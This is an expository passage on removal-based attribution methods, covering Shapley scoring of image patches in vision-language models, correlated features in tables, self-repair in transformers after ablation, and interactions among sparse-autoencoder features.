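In *Patchwise Cooperative Game-based Interpretability Method for Large Vision-language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) score the patches of a picture by their effect on the probability of a vision-language model's written answer to a question about the picture. They divide the picture into a 12-by-12 grid, set random patches to zero, and record this probability for 1,000 masked versions.

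They then train a very small network to predict the probability from a list of 144 ones and zeros that shows which patches are visible. The small network replaces the large model in all further calculations, so they can estimate Shapley values from many more coalitions. An explanation still takes about 150 seconds on four graphics cards for a model with seven billion parameters.

The small network can learn only from the masks it receives. If the masks hide a random half of the patches, as LIME's do, probably none of the 1,000 leaves fewer than 50 patches visible. Yet about a third of the Shapley value's weight lies on coalitions that small. For a large object, the small network would then have to guess where the probability falls.

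Zhu and colleagues computed the scores by replacing patches with zeros, but tested them with ROAD, which fills in removed patches using their neighbours. Removing the top-ranked 10% of patches sharply lowered the probability of the answer, while removing the bottom-ranked 90% hardly changed it. They also asked 60 people to mark the three patches that mattered most for their own answers. For LLaVA-v1.5-7B, the top-scoring patch was on average 0.9 patch widths from the nearest marked one, compared with 3.6 for an existing tool based on the model's attention.

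These results provide little evidence about saturation. People could skip a picture if the object covered too many patches to choose three, so the comparison probably includes few of the large objects for which saturation is worst. The model may also compensate by using other patches that show the same object, or by using its language part to predict a likely answer from the question alone, especially when the answer is "yes" or "no". The model's output for a blank picture would help distinguish these possibilities.

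### Correlated columns in a table

Columns in a table often repeat each other. Suppose a model predicts house prices from a table that lists the floor area in both square metres and square feet. After rescaling, both columns contain the same number z, and a linear model computes

$$f = \beta_1 z + \beta_2 z$$

When a linear model has two identical columns with weights β₁ and β₂, only the sum β₁ + β₂ affects its predictions, so how the columns share the weight depends on training. A penalty on the squared weights divides it equally. A penalty on their absolute values is the same for any split without opposite signs, so one column can end up with all the weight.

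If z has mean zero, marginal removal gives the columns scores of β₁z and β₂z, so a column whose coefficient was set to zero in training gets a score of zero. With conditional removal, the Shapley value splits the credit equally, as it did for the feature and its copy. The choice of removal method can therefore determine whether the columns share credit or one gets none, even though it has no effect on the model's predictions.

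An example in the documentation of the machine learning library scikit-learn shows how much correlation between features can lower their measured importance. It trains a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to diagnose breast tumours from 30 measurements, many of them strongly correlated. The forest is about 97% accurate. Shuffling any one measurement between patients lowers its accuracy by at most about 1.2 percentage points, so every measurement seems unimportant. A new forest trained on only one measurement from each correlated group has about the same accuracy.

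Because the data are redundant, trees that use a correlated column can still give the right diagnosis when one column is shuffled. Shuffling groups of correlated columns together would prevent this compensation, but someone has to choose the groups.

### Self-repair inside a network

Researchers also use removal to find out what the parts of a network do. In a transformer, each attention head adds a vector to a running total that later layers read. If we ignore a final rescaling step, the logit of each possible next word is a sum of direct contributions, one from each component. To remove a head, researchers usually replace its output with an average, or with its output on another prompt. This takes away the head's direct contribution, but it also changes what later components receive. If a_i is the head's contribution, and a_c and a′_c are those of a later component c before and after the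 removal, then

$$\text{fall in logit} = a_i - \sum_{c \text{ later}} (a'_c - a_c)$$

Suppose head A adds 3 to the logit of the correct word, and a later head B adds nothing. When we switch A off, B starts adding 2. The logit falls by only 1, which understates A's contribution by two thirds.

In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath and colleagues removed attention layers from a language model while it completed factual statements. A later attention layer often increased its contribution, and some late layers that normally suppress the most likely word also suppressed it less. The model's developers had trained it without dropout, so it had not learned to compensate through training with parts missing.

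Rushing and Nanda measured the effect more widely in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024). They removed single heads from models of several families and sizes as the models processed ordinary text. Later components usually restored only part of the lost contribution, though sometimes they restored more than the head had contributed, and the amount varied greatly between prompts. Some of this restoration comes from the final rescaling step, which divides the running total by its size. If removing a head makes the total smaller, all the other contributions grow. They found that this alone could restore up to 30% of a head's direct contribution.

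In self-repair, removing head A changes what head B does. This differs from redundancy in a photograph of a dog, where covering the ear leaves the pixels of the nose unchanged.

This makes it harder to decide what a correct score would be. In the example, let v(∅) = 0, v(A) = 3, v(B) = 2 and v(AB) = 3. Leave-one-out gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 0. The Shapley values are 2 and 1, so B gets credit even though it contributed nothing to the original output. That is reasonable if we want to know what the network can do with some parts missing. The direct contributions of 3 and 0 are better if we want to know what it did on this prompt.

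### Coalitions of sparse-autoencoder features

The parts of a network can be sparse autoencoder features as well as heads or layers. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's internal activation as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned set. These directions are the features, and many of them correspond to recognisable concepts. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) asked whether the combined effect of several features equals the sum of their separate effects.

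They treat the 16 most active features at one layer and one word position as the players. If h is the original activation, z_i the strength of feature i and d_i its direction, the activation for coalition S is

$$\tilde h(S) = h - \sum_{i \notin S} z_i d_i$$

where the sum covers only the 16 selected features. Everything else in the activation stays fixed. They run the remaining layers on the new activation and measure a behaviour g(S), such as how strongly the model prefers the correct verb form. For each prompt, they sample 384 random coalitions, fit a model to 256 of them and test it on the rest.

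Their main measure is the share of the variation in g that the best additive model a(S) leaves unexplained:

$$\mathrm{SAR}_1 = \frac{\min_a \mathbb{E}\big[(g(S) - a(S))^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}\, g(S)}$$

If any one of r features were enough to produce the behaviour, the residual would be 1 − r/(2^r − 1), or 0.33 for two features and 0.84 for five. Ma and colleagues found much smaller values in many settings, so the features' effects were often close to additive. They also replaced the 16 features with random mixtures that had the same total and covered the same space. The mixtures had higher residuals in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour. For verb agreement in Mistral-7B, for example, the median residual was 0.120 for the mixtures and 0.022 for the learned features.

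Adding a term for every pair of features improved the predicted ranking of coalitions in all 18 combinations, raising the average rank correlation from 0.978 to 0.996. The gain was much larger in an experiment that steered a model by adding different combinations of 16 published feature directions and measured its response to 1,400 exam questions. There, the correlation rose from 0.587 to 0.779, and the unexplained share fell from 0.64 to 0.39.

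A low residual doesn't rule out redundancy. If any one of the 16 features were enough to produce the behaviour, only the one coalition in 65,536 that removes them all would change it. A sample of 384 coalitions would almost certainly miss that one, and the estimated residual would be zero. The high rank correlations suggest that this was uncommon, because the additive models predicted differences between coalitions. But an unselected feature could still carry the same evidence as a selected one, and no coalition in this game removes unselected features.

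The experiment also doesn't separate redundancy from self-repair, because both make the joint effect of removing two features larger than the sum of their separate effects. In eight of nine comparisons, the residual was lower at a late layer than at an early one. This fits with some of the interaction coming from the layers after the removal, since fewer layers follow a late one. Recording how each later component's contribution changes, as studies of self-repair do, would test that explanation directly.
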